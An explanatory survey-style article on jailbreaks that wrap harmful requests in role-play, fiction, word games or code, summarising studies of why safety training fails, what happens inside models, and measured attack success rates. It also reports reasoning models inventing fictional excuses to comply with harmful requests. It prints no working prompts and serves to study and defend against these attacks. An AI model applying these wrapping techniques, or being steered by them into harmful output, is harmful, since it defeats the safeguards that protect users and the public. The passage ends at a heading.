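# Jailbreaks that wrap a harmful request in a scenario: role-play, word games, code completion and fictional plans compared

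## What is a scenario-wrapping jailbreak?

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a language model to produce content that its safety training would normally make it refuse. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026), a survey of the field by Chen, Li and colleagues, traces the word to smartphones, where since 2007 it has meant removing the restrictions that a manufacturer builds into a device. The analogy is loose, because someone who jailbreaks a chatbot only types text and doesn't alter the model. A scenario-wrapping jailbreak puts the harmful request inside another task, such as playing a role, solving a puzzle, finishing a program or writing a plot, so that the model produces the harmful material while doing that task.

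*A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) defines "jailbreak" for MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. Following emerging ISO terminology, it defines a jailbreak as a user's attempt to get around a model's safety constraints while the model is in use. This excludes other attacks that people sometimes group with jailbreaks, such as tampering with the training data, breaking into the software around the model, or hiding instructions in a document that the model will later read.

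### What safety training does

A chat model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from a very large and varied body of writing. Developers then train it to follow instructions and, in safety training, to refuse certain categories of request. Typically, people or other models rate its answers, and developers adjust the model towards the higher-rated ones. The model learns which requests to refuse, but it usually still has the knowledge needed to answer them. A jailbreak tries to stop the model from treating a request as one it should refuse.

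Developers no longer train models only to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes a reward that penalises unsafe output according to its severity and gives credit for any safe help. The model learns to give a partial answer or a redirection where an older model would have refused outright. OpenAI developed the method partly because yes-or-no refusal boundaries are brittle, and used it in GPT-5. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models towards constructive answers, makes the same criticism of safety training that centres on refusals. Many developers also filter the inputs and outputs of the finished model, as Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes in its coverage of the International AI Safety Report. So a jailbreak of a current product may have to get past filters as well as the model's training, and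 a reply can be safe without being a refusal.

### The request and its wrapper

The most widely used account of why jailbreaks work is *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). It starts with a prompt P that the model would refuse, and its mild running example asks which tools would cut down a stop sign. The attacker instead submits a modified prompt, P′, and succeeds if the model's reply is an on-topic answer to P. P is the underlying request, and the wrapper is everything that P′ adds to it or changes in it.

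An attack counts as successful only if the reply answers P. A model that gets lost in a puzzle and starts talking about something else has neither refused nor helped the attacker, so Wei and colleagues put such replies in a separate category, "unclear". They did not grade the harmful answers for accuracy or quality, though they remark that these often looked informative.

Separating the request from the wrapper is useful because they vary independently. The request determines the kind of harm, the wrapper determines how the attacker pursues it, and one wrapper usually fits many requests. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) bases its test on this separation. It tests the model on each plain request, called a seed prompt, both unchanged and wrapped. If the wrapped versions draw harmful replies more often, the wrapper is probably the reason.

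Four wrappers recur in the literature:

- In role-play, the attacker asks the model to answer as a character, often one without scruples.
- A fictional plan presents the request as material for a story, such as the scheme of its villain.
- A word game takes the telling words out of the request and leaves the model to work out what they were.
- Code completion turns the request into a missing part of an unfinished program, which the model then supplies.

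The boundaries between these types are conventions, and published taxonomies draw them differently. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) had 48 students at Sapienza University of Rome attack an Italian language model, then labelled the 1,364 resulting conversations using seven families. One family includes role-play, fictional framing and requests that pose as research. Another covers encoding and obfuscation. A third includes requests for code that would indirectly do the harmful thing, along with attacks that overload the model with distractions. The MLCommons taxonomy of Maple and colleagues separates persona prompts from prompts that build up a scenario, and it groups structured containers such as data formats with encodings. Neither taxonomy has a clear place for code completion.

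### Two explanations of why safety training fails

The first explanation that Wei and colleagues propose is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and stay safe, and these goals can conflict. A jailbreak can be written so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or breaking off a text in an unusual way, both of which training has penalised. A detailed instruction to stay in character creates this conflict, because the model has been trained extensively to follow such instructions and because a character in a text seldom drops an established voice to state a safety policy.

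Even during safety training, safety competes with other aims in the training objective. The method behind InstructGPT, the model on which OpenAI based GPT-4, rewards answers that people prefer, but it also penalises the model for drifting away from its pretrained version and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text. Wei and colleagues argue that making the model bigger does not remove this conflict. They tested the idea by changing the instructions in an attack but not the harmful request. With a list of rules about how to word the reply, GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 25% of 32 harmful prompts, but it answered none when they inverted the rules.

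The second explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that pretraining uses far more text, and far more varied text, than safety training, so a model learns abilities that safety training does not cover. The model may comply with a harmful prompt that uses one of these abilities because it has not been taught to refuse in that setting. The clearest example in the study was Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both leading models in early 2023, could follow instructions written in Base64. Their safety training probably included few or no encoded requests, although the companies had not published enough for outsiders to check.

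Results across three models suggest that role-play and encoded prompts exploit different weaknesses. The most effective public role-play prompt in the study succeeded on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% with GPT-4, and none with Claude v1.3, which Anthropic appears to have trained specifically against harmful role-play. The main encoded attack reversed this order, succeeding on 3%, 34% and 38% of requests respectively. It rarely worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo because the model could not interpret the encoded prompts, and 91% of its replies to them were classed as "unclear".

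All three models and their percentages are long out of date, but the point about comprehension has held up better. In the 2026 benchmark, Maple and colleagues describe a capability threshold for attacks that require decoding. A model below the threshold responds harmlessly only because it cannot understand the prompt. Once a model passes the threshold, the attack works unless safety training has covered that particular form. A model can therefore become easier to jailbreak by becoming more capable, which is the main reason Wei and colleagues give for doubting that scale alone will help.

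On this account, role-play and fictional plans rely mainly on competing objectives, and word games mainly on mismatched generalisation. Code completion relies on both, since finishing a program is also an instruction to follow. It probably relies more on mismatched generalisation, because Wei and colleagues count unusual output formats among the things that safety training covers badly.

This sorting is tentative. If targeted training fixed Claude v1.3's weakness to role-play, then part of the original problem was missing coverage, which is the other explanation. Yet the model also refused a harmless control question inside the same role-play prompts, which looks very much like one objective winning at the expense of another. Wei and colleagues call both explanations hypotheses, which they could confirm only indirectly because the models were closed. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy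 of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the pair as a prominent hypothesis and the specific reasons for failure as insufficiently understood.

Attackers can also use both at once. The strongest attack in the 2023 study combined techniques of both kinds and succeeded on 94% of the 32 requests with GPT-4. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies the same idea to a newer model. Its hypothesis is that techniques that fail alone can succeed together, because the combination is further from anything in the safety training.

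### Framing and concealment

A more practical way to compare wrappers is by whether a reader can still see the request. Framing leaves the request readable but changes its apparent purpose, while concealment makes it unreadable until the model reassembles it. A rough test is to give someone a minute to read the prompt without writing anything down. If it is a role-play or a fictional plan, they can say what the attacker wants to know, though they may wonder whether the attacker means it. They often can't identify the request in a word game.

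Maple and colleagues suggest similar questions for building a taxonomy, namely whether the manipulation is visible or hidden, and whether it works through natural language or through formatting and encoding. For role-play, word games and fictional plans, the answers match, in that visible manipulation uses natural language and hidden manipulation uses formatting or encoding. Code completion is harder to classify. An unfinished program always changes the format, but the request inside it may be in plain English or disguised. If the request is in plain English, the program is a kind of framing. Code completion still mostly belongs with concealment, because the code-completion attacks that Chen and colleagues survey also reword or encrypt the request.

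Each wrapper changes one thing above all.

| Wrapper | What it mainly changes | How the task looks | Framing or concealment | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Who is speaking | A character's reply, in that character's voice | Framing | Competing objectives |
| Fictional plan | What the text is for | Part of a story, or help for its writer | Framing | Competing objectives |
| Word game | Which words appear | A puzzle whose solution restores the request | Concealment | Mismatched generalisation |
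| Code completion | What form the task takes | A program with a part missing | Usually concealment | Mostly mismatched generalisation, with some competing objectives |

Concealment and framing are hard to defend against for different reasons. A concealed request is plainly harmful once a model or filter has recovered it, but Wei and colleagues point out that a filter less capable than the model it guards may never recover it. They call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the underlying model. A framed request is easy to read but harder to judge, because novelists do write villains and people do play characters with chatbots for fun. A defence that refuses every request involving a villain will also refuse legitimate ones from novelists.

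The training described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* is based on how safe the output is rather than what the user seems to intend. This should help against framing in particular, because working instructions are just as usable when they appear in a villain's speech. Framing is still not a solved problem, since role-play attacks drew harmful replies more often than encoded attacks did in the MLCommons tests of 2026. Classifiers, separate models that screen prompts and replies, have to handle both framing and encoding.

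### Why researchers withhold the prompts

Readers can understand these jailbreaks without seeing the wording of one that works, and MLCommons does not publish it. Maple and colleagues withhold the exact prompts, the reusable templates, the procedures for transforming a request and the code, partly because publishing them would make misuse easier. Developers could also train against the published prompts and score better without making their models any more robust. Because Maple and colleagues treat every disclosure as irreversible, they weigh it against the worst realistic harm rather than the typical one. In 2023, Wei and colleagues similarly showed their findings to OpenAI and Anthropic before publishing and left out the prompts for their strongest attacks. JailbreakBench, an academic benchmark, publishes its attack materials so that other people can repeat its results, which withholding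 them prevents. MLCommons instead gives authorised auditors and researchers controlled access so that they can check its claims, but everyone else has to take more on trust.

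## How do role-play and fictional plans change the way a request is read?

Role-play and fictional plans are both forms of framing, so the harmful request stays in plain sight and only its apparent purpose changes.

### Role-play supplies a part and a motive

The attacker may ask the model to play someone without scruples, or may claim to be a researcher or an officer whose work gives them a reason to know about the subject and discuss it freely. Once the model has taken on a role, refusing the request also means failing to play that role, a conflict that Wei and colleagues call competing objectives.

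A chat model's ordinary manner is itself a kind of role. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Assistant Axis* that pretraining enables a model to continue text in the voice of many characters, and later training teaches it to play one in particular, a helpful and harmless assistant. They recorded activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text, as three open models played characters from a list of 275. They then subtracted the average activations for those characters from the average for the ordinary assistant. The result is a direction in the model's internal space that measures how assistant-like the model currently is.

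When Lu and colleagues tried 1,100 persona jailbreaks, the three models gave harmful replies to between 65.3% and 88.5% of them. Without the persona, the questions drew harmful replies 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. Pushing the activations towards the assistant end of the direction reduced harmful replies, and the models mostly answered the questions harmlessly instead of refusing. In two of the models, keeping the activations from falling below a typical assistant level cut harmful replies by nearly 60%, with no loss on four tests of general ability. At least part of a model's safe behaviour therefore seems to depend on the character it was trained to play, and can be lost when it plays another.

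In a separate test, a model answered an innocuous question in some role and then received a harmful one. Harmful replies were more common after roles further from the assistant persona, but the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52). Although the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, the model gave more harmful replies as the demon. Other roles can make a model safer. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a system that gives models roles such as a mother or a judge and adds role-playing critics to improve the drafts. With DeepSeek-V3, it cut unsafe outputs on a jailbreak benchmark from 81.4% to 3.6%.

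The stated purpose of a request can matter as much as the role being played. *DeflectBench* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to write fallacious arguments, varies the stated purpose in seven ways. Refusal rates differed sharply between purposes but hardly at all between the claims being argued. Under a framing labelled "coach", refusals fell to nearly zero in all four models. Two of the models refused more often when the user openly said they intended to manipulate people, and the other two seemed unaffected.

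Some of that fall in refusals may be reasonable. Under the coach framing, between 89.2% and 99.1% of the compliant answers included labels that apparently marked the fallacies as fallacies, which is what a teacher would want. False motives are hard to deal with because many people really do have the motive the attacker claims, and the model usually can't check.

### Fictional plans turn instruction into description

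A fictional plan gives the harmful aim to a character. The user might ask for a scene in which a thief explains how he will get into a museum, so the story provides a reason to spell out the steps. Because the request appears to be for a description of what someone does, a model that has learned to refuse people who ask how to do it may treat this as a different task.

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, distinguish role-play from requests to continue a story. They argue that in role-play the setting changes but the intention doesn't, and the model is aware that it is answering the question within a game. In their account, a request to continue a story also changes the intention, because the task is now to write a paragraph rather than to answer a question. The model may then not recognise that its paragraph contains the prohibited answer. They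 inferred this from ChatGPT's behaviour, since they had no access to its internals.

Many prompts combine role-play and fiction, for instance by asking the model to speak as the villain of a scene. In those prompts, the difference between the two is mostly one of emphasis.

### Is it "only fiction"?

Most of what fiction contains is harmless. A character can lie to his family and boast about a murder without teaching the reader anything that would help to commit one. The exception is working detail, such as the right quantities and the order of the steps. A reader can copy these out of the scene and use them, because their accuracy doesn't depend on which character speaks them. A simple test is to delete the story and see whether what remains would work as instructions.

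Some models invent an innocent reason for a harmful request themselves. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. When asked plainly for help with a website promoting white supremacy, one such model first wrote that this was illegal in many places, then that the user might be curious or writing a story. Its final answer called the site a mock-up for education or satire and gave a step-by-step guide to making one. The user had not mentioned a story or satire, and the guide was just as usable with the new label.

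A fictional scene rarely needs technical detail that would work in real life. Readers have to believe that the character knows what she is doing, and a writer can achieve that with her confidence, a little jargon and a cut to the aftermath. A heist film can show a safecracker at work for several minutes without teaching anyone to open a safe. Some thriller writers pride themselves on technical accuracy, and some readers enjoy it, so working detail does sometimes matter. But a novelist can leave out a crucial step and lose almost none of those readers, and the incomplete procedure may be useless to an attacker.

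Models often fail to give writers convincing villains. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of characters across the moral spectrum, reports that leading models played antagonists less faithfully than benevolent figures. They struggled most with deceit, manipulation and selfishness, which the paper attributes to a conflict with safety training. Jailbreaks exploit the same conflict between staying in character and staying safe, but here safety training prevails and makes the portrayal less faithful. Portraying these traits doesn't require a working procedure, so a developer could in principle allow much nastier villains while still withholding instructions. The paper calls for training that teaches models to distinguish harmful content from simulated antagonism.

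Removing the story to see whether a harmful procedure remains is a less useful test when the text itself does the harm. A villain's speech may be usable propaganda, and someone could send a fraudster's letter from a novel to a real victim unchanged. These passages contain no separate procedure to extract, so a judge has to ask whether the whole passage would do damage outside the book.

### Pretending in the prompts of 2023

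Early evidence for how common these wrappers were comes from Liu and colleagues, who collected prompts from Jailbreak Chat, a website where users shared jailbreaks for ChatGPT. From prompts dated 11 February to 27 April 2023, they judged 78 to be designed specifically to get past ChatGPT's safety measures. Three of the researchers independently sorted these into eight patterns from an existing technical report. They then met to resolve disagreements, revised the categories and sorted the prompts again, ending with ten patterns in three broad types. A prompt could belong to more than one type.

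Of the 78 prompts, 76 (97.44%) used pretending, a type of jailbreak that changes the setting of the conversation but keeps its aim. Pretending was the only type present in 77.6% of the prompts. Privilege escalation, which tries to make the model drop its restrictions altogether, appeared in 17.96%, and attention shifting, which changes both the setting and the task, appeared in 6.41%. Of the two prompts without pretending, one placed the question inside a small program and the other asked the model to enter a special mode.

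Liu and colleagues think pretending was popular because it is easy. It only takes a change of context, whereas a prompt built around translation needs someone who knows two languages. They count story continuation as attention shifting, so the figure for pretending does not cover all fiction. Judging by the number of attempts they list for each pattern, about 70 prompts in the collection used role-play and only three asked the model to continue a text, although the role-play often included a fictional scene.

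The collection contains prompts that people shared in early 2023 for models OpenAI has long since replaced, and it can't show how often anyone used each prompt. It does show how quickly users adapted. DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", was a family of persona prompts that users kept rewriting as OpenAI blocked older versions. When Liu and colleagues tested these prompts, version 5.0 from late February succeeded 93 times, and version 9.0, written nine days later, succeeded in all 200 attempts.

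PAIR and DeepInception, two attacks from later in 2023, are often cited in this literature. PAIR automates the repeated rewording of a request, and *Recent advancements in LLM Red-Teaming* (2024) describes it as inspired by social engineering. According to *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024), DeepInception exploits a model's ability to play characters by involving it in layered scenarios.

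### What framing does inside a model

Researchers can now test what Liu and colleagues had to guess, because anyone can record the activations of an open model. They usually average the activations over many harmful requests and subtract the average over harmless ones. The difference is a direction, and a prompt's position along it indicates how strongly the model represents that prompt as harmful. A similar comparison gives a direction for refusal. Researchers can also add or remove a direction in the activations and see whether the reply changes.

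Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that the two directions are distinct in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 models. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a few formatting tokens follow the user's last word before the reply begins. The activations at the last token of the user's instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to comply. The activations at the last formatting token grouped by whether the model would refuse.

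To check that the harmfulness and refusal directions were different, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether harmless requests could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed its answer from no to yes. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at no, although it makes a model refuse when the model is simply given a request. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply, as the researchers saw with some jailbreak prompts.

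*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) is the most direct study of role-play. It tested four open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 7 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers took 520 harmful requests from one benchmark and 400 from another, and paired each with a harmless request on the same topic and in the same form. They put both versions into four wrappers, which presented the request as academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise or historical case analysis. Depending on the model and benchmark, the models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the plain harmful requests but only 0% to 10.4% of the wrapped ones, averaged over the four wrappers.

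Chowdhury and colleagues measured how much of the difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests remains when the requests are wrapped. Let r be the average difference when the requests are asked plainly, and d the average difference when they are wrapped. Their score is (d · r) / (r · r). A score near 1 means that the wrapper has left the difference intact along the direction of r, and a score near 0 means that almost none of it remains along that direction.

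For requests that the models refused when plain but no longer refused when wrapped, the score was between 0.75 and 0.80 at the words of the request and between 0.09 and 0.14 at the tokens that open the reply. When the models still refused the wrapped request, the score at the opening of the reply was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30. These figures come from the later layers of three models on one benchmark. They suggest that role-play mostly leaves the model's representation of harm in place but weakens its influence on how the reply begins.

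The plain prompts had a standard system message, a short instruction placed before the user's text, and the wrapped prompts did not, so the missing message might explain some of the change. But Gemma doesn't accept system messages, so neither kind of prompt had one, and it still showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the opening of the reply.

Editing the activations at the start of the reply also changed whether the models refused. With the best settings, adding back the missing difference restored refusal for every request tested, while removing the direction from plain requests stopped the models from refusing up to 96.8% of them. Chowdhury and colleagues treat these tests as exploratory because they used the same requests to find the direction and to test it. In later tests on fresh requests, edits that undid the effect of the scenario also raised refusals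 of harmless requests, by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. This suggests that such edits work more by increasing refusal in general than by restoring the models' ability to recognize harm.

The persona increased harmful compliance less than the scenario or the accompanying instructions did. Chowdhury and colleagues tested all three in every combination. Adding the scenario to a prompt that already had the instructions raised compliance by 38.4 points on average, and adding the instructions to a prompt that already had the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona to a prompt with both raised it by a further 12.4. This fits the idea of competing objectives quite well, since much of the effect comes from instructions that the model has been trained to follow.

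They also looked for an internal difference between carrying out an activity and analysing it, a distinction close to that between instruction and description. In Llama, they copied the outputs of a few attention heads, components that move information between tokens, from prompts asking the model to carry out the activity into prompts asking it to analyse the activity. Harmful compliance fell by 43.8 to 59.4 points. But swapping between different wordings of the analysis instruction also changed compliance, so they could not conclude that these heads track the distinction.

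### When the harm signal fades too

Earlier studies reached a different conclusion. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) tested 25 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful prompts and four models, and found that effective jailbreaks weakened the representation of harmfulness in most of the models. A study by He et al. trained classifiers on the activations of five models and found that activations for prompts from seven jailbreak methods shifted towards those for safe prompts.

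Part of the disagreement may come from where the researchers measured. Ball and colleagues measured mainly at the tag that ends the instruction, and noted that other work had linked activations there to the decision to refuse. Some of the drop they measured may therefore have been in refusal. The choice of attacks also matters. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) reports that, across 10,800 attempts using 35 methods, classifiers trained to predict success for one family of attacks did not work well on others, which suggests that the families work through different mechanisms.

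In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found such differences when they compared successful examples of three attacks in Llama-3.1-8B. They measured the harm and refusal signals before the reply and over its first 32 tokens. The patterns in Qwen-2.5-7B were similar.

| Attack | What it does | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
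| DAN | Assigns a persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR | Rewords the request | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Disguises the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

The persona prompt had the effect that the work of Zhao and Chowdhury would predict. The PAIR prompts reversed the pattern. Oddly, the models complied while their refusal signal was active, so that signal can't be the only thing that determines the reply. With both attacks, the signals returned strongly once the model was writing harmful text, but Chua and colleagues argue that by then it was too late for the model to switch to a refusal. Unlike framing, rewording changes the request itself, but an attacker can do both at once, and a softened request inside a story may look harmless to the model as well as to a casual reader.

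There is less direct evidence on fictional plans than on personas, and the four wrappers Chowdhury and colleagues studied were professional settings rather than villains' stories. The closest evidence comes from Yong and Bach, whose models, after training on mathematics and code, justified complying with harmful requests by assuming a fictional or educational purpose. In more than 85% of these cases, the model had first recognised the request as harmful. In 102 examples from one model, the sentence introducing this excuse lowered the internal harm signal by an average of 2.9 on the researchers' scale and raised the compliance signal by 3.1. Neither signal changed much when the researchers made the model write a different sentence at the same point. Strengthening the harm signal brought refusals back.

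An invented purpose can therefore weaken the model's representation of harm itself, at least when the model produces the excuse in its reasoning. Whether a user's fictional plan has the same effect is still uncertain. Training may help in either case. Yong and Bach found that adding as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training data brought the refusal rate on plain harmful requests above 95%, although the model still sometimes produced an excuse.

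### What a defender can still read

Role-play and fictional plans usually leave the underlying request readable in the prompt, which helps anyone defending a model. In the wrappers that Chowdhury and colleagues used, the request appeared in the same words as when they asked it plainly. A filter can judge such a request apart from the persona or plot around it, without decoding anything. With persona prompts, a defender may also be able to detect harm from the model's own activations, where the signal often survives. Both approaches are harder when the request is reworded or a plot spreads it over several scenes. Removing the persona or plot also removes a genuine novelist's reason for asking, so the bare request is better evidence of what a full answer would contain than of why the user wants it.

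## How do word games and unfinished programs hide a request?

Most role-play prompts state the request in readable text, so a filter can check it. Word games and most code wrappers break the request into pieces, which the model has to reassemble before it can answer. A person or filter checking the prompt has to reassemble them too.

### What stays visible

A word game replaces the most alarming word in a request with clues from which the model can infer it, and leaves most of the sentence unchanged. Wei and colleagues' mild example asks which tools would cut down a stop sign. If an attacker replaced "stop sign" with clues, a filter that looks for particular words would find nothing, but a reader would still see that someone wants to cut something down and is avoiding saying what.

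The word can be missing from the reply as well. *WordGame* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an example in which Claude 3 solves the puzzle and then keeps using the placeholder instead of the word. Someone who saw only the instructions in the reply would have to guess their subject.

How much a word game conceals depends on the request. Sometimes only one noun reveals the harm, and the rest of the sentence looks harmless once that noun is hidden. In other requests the verb or the stated purpose is just as revealing, so the sentence still looks suspicious without the noun.

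A code wrapper stores the request as data in a program, much as a shop's software might store a customer's name, and asks the model to write the missing part of the program, which would contain the answer. This looks like a task programmers routinely give coding assistants. A reader sees mostly commands, brackets and variable names, and the request may be broken up or encoded among them. In the simplest versions, the whole request appears in the program as an English sentence, and anyone who reads past the syntax will find it.

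A reader can check a word game by working out one word with help from the rest of the sentence, but checking a code wrapper requires working out what the program does with its data, which may take some knowledge of programming.

### What preference training teaches

Neither disguise would work well if the model refused the request after reassembling it. One explanation for why it may not refuse lies in how developers train models on comparisons. Each training example contains a prompt and two answers, one marked as better. For a harmful prompt, the better answer is usually a polite refusal and the worse one is the harmful content, so the model learns to favour the refusal.

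Direct preference optimisation, a common method, does this by reducing a quantity called the loss. For one harmful prompt it is

loss = −log σ(β(r − h))

Here r measures how much more likely the refusal has become since this stage of training began, calculated as the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its original probability, and h is the same measure for the harmful answer. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from where it started.

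Before training changes the model, r and h are both 0, so σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then makes the refusal twice as likely and the harmful answer half as likely. With β set to 1, σ gives 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. The loss depends only on the gap between r and h, so training widens that gap.

The formula covers only one prompt and two answers to it. A trained model also refuses prompts it has never seen, because the same parameters produce all its replies, and a change made for one prompt carries over to others that the model processes in a similar way. Refusal usually carries over when someone rewords a plain request, but this is less certain when the request is written as a puzzle or a program.

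Zhang and colleagues argue that a disguised request can fall outside the training examples in two ways. The first is by leaving certain words out of the question. These words recur in the harmful prompts used for training, and a model can come to rely on them as a sign that it should refuse. Without them, the prompt looks less like the ones the model learned to refuse.

The expected reply to a puzzle prompt works through the puzzle, but the refusals and harmful answers in the safety training data don't. Suppose that, before this training, the stock refusal and the stock harmful answer each had a one-in-a-million chance of following the prompt. If training doubles the chance of the refusal and halves the chance of the harmful answer, more than 99.999% of the probability still belongs to other replies. The model has learned to prefer one unlikely answer over another, which does little to determine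 what it will write. The same applies to an unfinished program, where the expected reply is more code.

The point about answers is too strong if taken strictly. A model can refuse any prompt, including a puzzle, and could learn from enough varied examples to refuse whenever it works out that a request is harmful. Zhang and colleagues also have some evidence that the question matters more. On a small sample of requests, hiding the word alone raised the success rate from zero to between 38% and 98% on four models. Changing the expected form of the answer as well raised the rate a lot further for Claude 3, but much less for GPT-4. The whole account remains a hypothesis because outsiders can't inspect the preference data behind commercial models.

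For code, the best early evidence comes from *CodeAttack* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which compared three versions of a code wrapper on eight models. The average success rate was 51% for the version closest to ordinary text, 68% for the next and 78% for the one furthest from it. Mismatched generalisation would predict this pattern, because safety training had mostly used ordinary text.

Distance from ordinary text can't explain everything Ren and colleagues found. With the wrapper closest to ordinary text, Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to 40% of requests, while CodeLlama 70B, the same model with further training on code, did so for 93%. Llama 2 could evidently follow such programs, since its rate rose to 90% with the next closest wrapper. Ren and colleagues suggest that training on code teaches a model to put finishing the program ahead of avoiding harm, which sounds more like competing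 objectives. The further training may also have undone some of the original safety training, and the comparison can't separate these possibilities.

### The capability threshold

A disguise only works on a model that can decode it, which is the idea behind the capability threshold that Maple and colleagues describe. The attack success rate is therefore low both for a model below the threshold and for one above it whose safety training covers the disguise. Testers can't tell from this rate alone whether a model is safe or just unable to decode the request. To find out, they can put harmless requests into the same disguise, for example a word game whose hidden word is "bread", and check whether the model understands them. They can also count refusals separately from replies that miss the point, as Wei and colleagues did with their "unclear" category.

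| Model | Harmless request in the disguise | Harmful request in the disguise | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot undo the disguise | Wrong or muddled answer | Wrong or muddled answer | Low |
| Can undo it, but its safety training does not cover it | Correct answer | Harmful answer | High |
| Can undo it, and its safety training covers it | Correct answer | Refusal or safe partial answer | Low |
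| Refuses anything in the disguise | Refusal | Refusal | Low |

The harmless requests reveal the complication in the last row. A model that has learned to refuse all puzzles will look very safe in an attack test, but it will frustrate people who send harmless ones.

A developer needs to know which row a model belongs to, because a low rate that comes from failing to solve the puzzles may rise when a newer version gets better at them.

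In Ren and colleagues' results, one model clearly fell below the threshold. Moving from the middle version of their wrapper to the one furthest from ordinary text raised the success rate on a late-2023 version of GPT-4 from 32% to 81%, but lowered it on the small Llama 2 7B from 88% to 54%. Llama 2's rate fell because it misread the task, not because it had become more careful. The smaller models often mistook the first word of the request for the whole task, which made their answers less accurate as well as less harmful.

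Individual replies can be harder to classify than the table suggests. In some of the same tests, GPT-4 and Claude 2 replaced the harmful task with a harmless one. For example, when given a disguised request for a fake news article that might cause panic, a model would complete the program with a list of healthy eating habits. Ren and colleagues interpret this substitution as a result of the model's safety training, although it looks like a failure to understand the request.

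Graders can also make the opposite mistake and count confused replies as successful jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues describe replies to earlier attacks that used harmless words as code names for harmful ones. One model mixed up the two meanings and explained that firearms are made up of a peel, a stem and fruit. GPT-4, acting as the judge, counted this as a success.

### Which models are above it?

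Much of the later evidence comes from ciphers, which also depend on the model's ability to decode the request but scramble all of it instead of one word. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on requests from 12 risk categories. Its cipher attack succeeded on 1% of requests with Llama 3.1 8B, 5% with Claude 3.5 and 47% with DeepSeek-R1.

These figures seem to show that Llama 3.1 8B can't decode the ciphers, DeepSeek-R1 decodes them and complies, and Claude 3.5 decodes them and refuses. The other attacks in the benchmark make this reading more plausible. PAIR, which rewords a request in ordinary language, succeeded on 62% of requests with Llama, so that model was not very cautious in general. Across 15 attacks, the average success rate against Claude was only 11%. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 50% with little variation between attacks, which suggests that its weakness was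 not specific to ciphers. But the researchers did not test why the rates differed, and only testing the models on harmless requests in the same ciphers could settle that question.

Results from a newer benchmark, *aiXamine* (2026), suggest that developers have since extended their safeguards to ciphers. On its robustness scale, where higher is safer, OpenAI's score rose from 64.85 for GPT-4o to 96.80 for GPT-5, and Anthropic's from 71.55 for Claude 3.5 to 99.88 for Claude 4.5. The newer models are very unlikely to be worse at reading ciphers, so their higher scores are more likely due to better safety training or better filtering.

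However, the two benchmarks give very different results for some models. In *TeleAI-Safety*, the cipher attack succeeded on 61% of requests with GPT-5, the highest rate for any of the nine proprietary models, while Claude 3.5 did far better than its *aiXamine* score suggests. The requests, the ciphers and the graders may all have differed between the benchmarks. A model can also resist one cipher but not another, and a single score for "ciphers" may hide that difference.

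A model's size doesn't reliably predict which side of the threshold it is on. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested CipherChat, a cipher attack from 2023, on ten models. It succeeded most often on Mistral 7B, one of the smallest, with a rate of 68%, compared with 20.5% on Llama 3 8B, which is about the same size. Mistral's safety training was weaker, according to Xu and colleagues, so a modest ability to follow the attack may have been enough.

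The lowest rate in that test was 0.5%, on OpenAI's o1-mini, which works through a problem before it answers. Xu and colleagues think such models resist jailbreaks better partly because developers train them to consider safety rules while they reason. This should be especially useful against hidden requests, because once the model has written out the solution to a puzzle, the request is in plain language again and the model can judge it before starting its reply.

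The 47% for DeepSeek-R1, which was also trained to reason, shows that reasoning ability alone isn't enough. If a model decodes a request carefully without checking whether it should answer, reasoning only makes its decoding more reliable.

### Four early attacks and what later tests found

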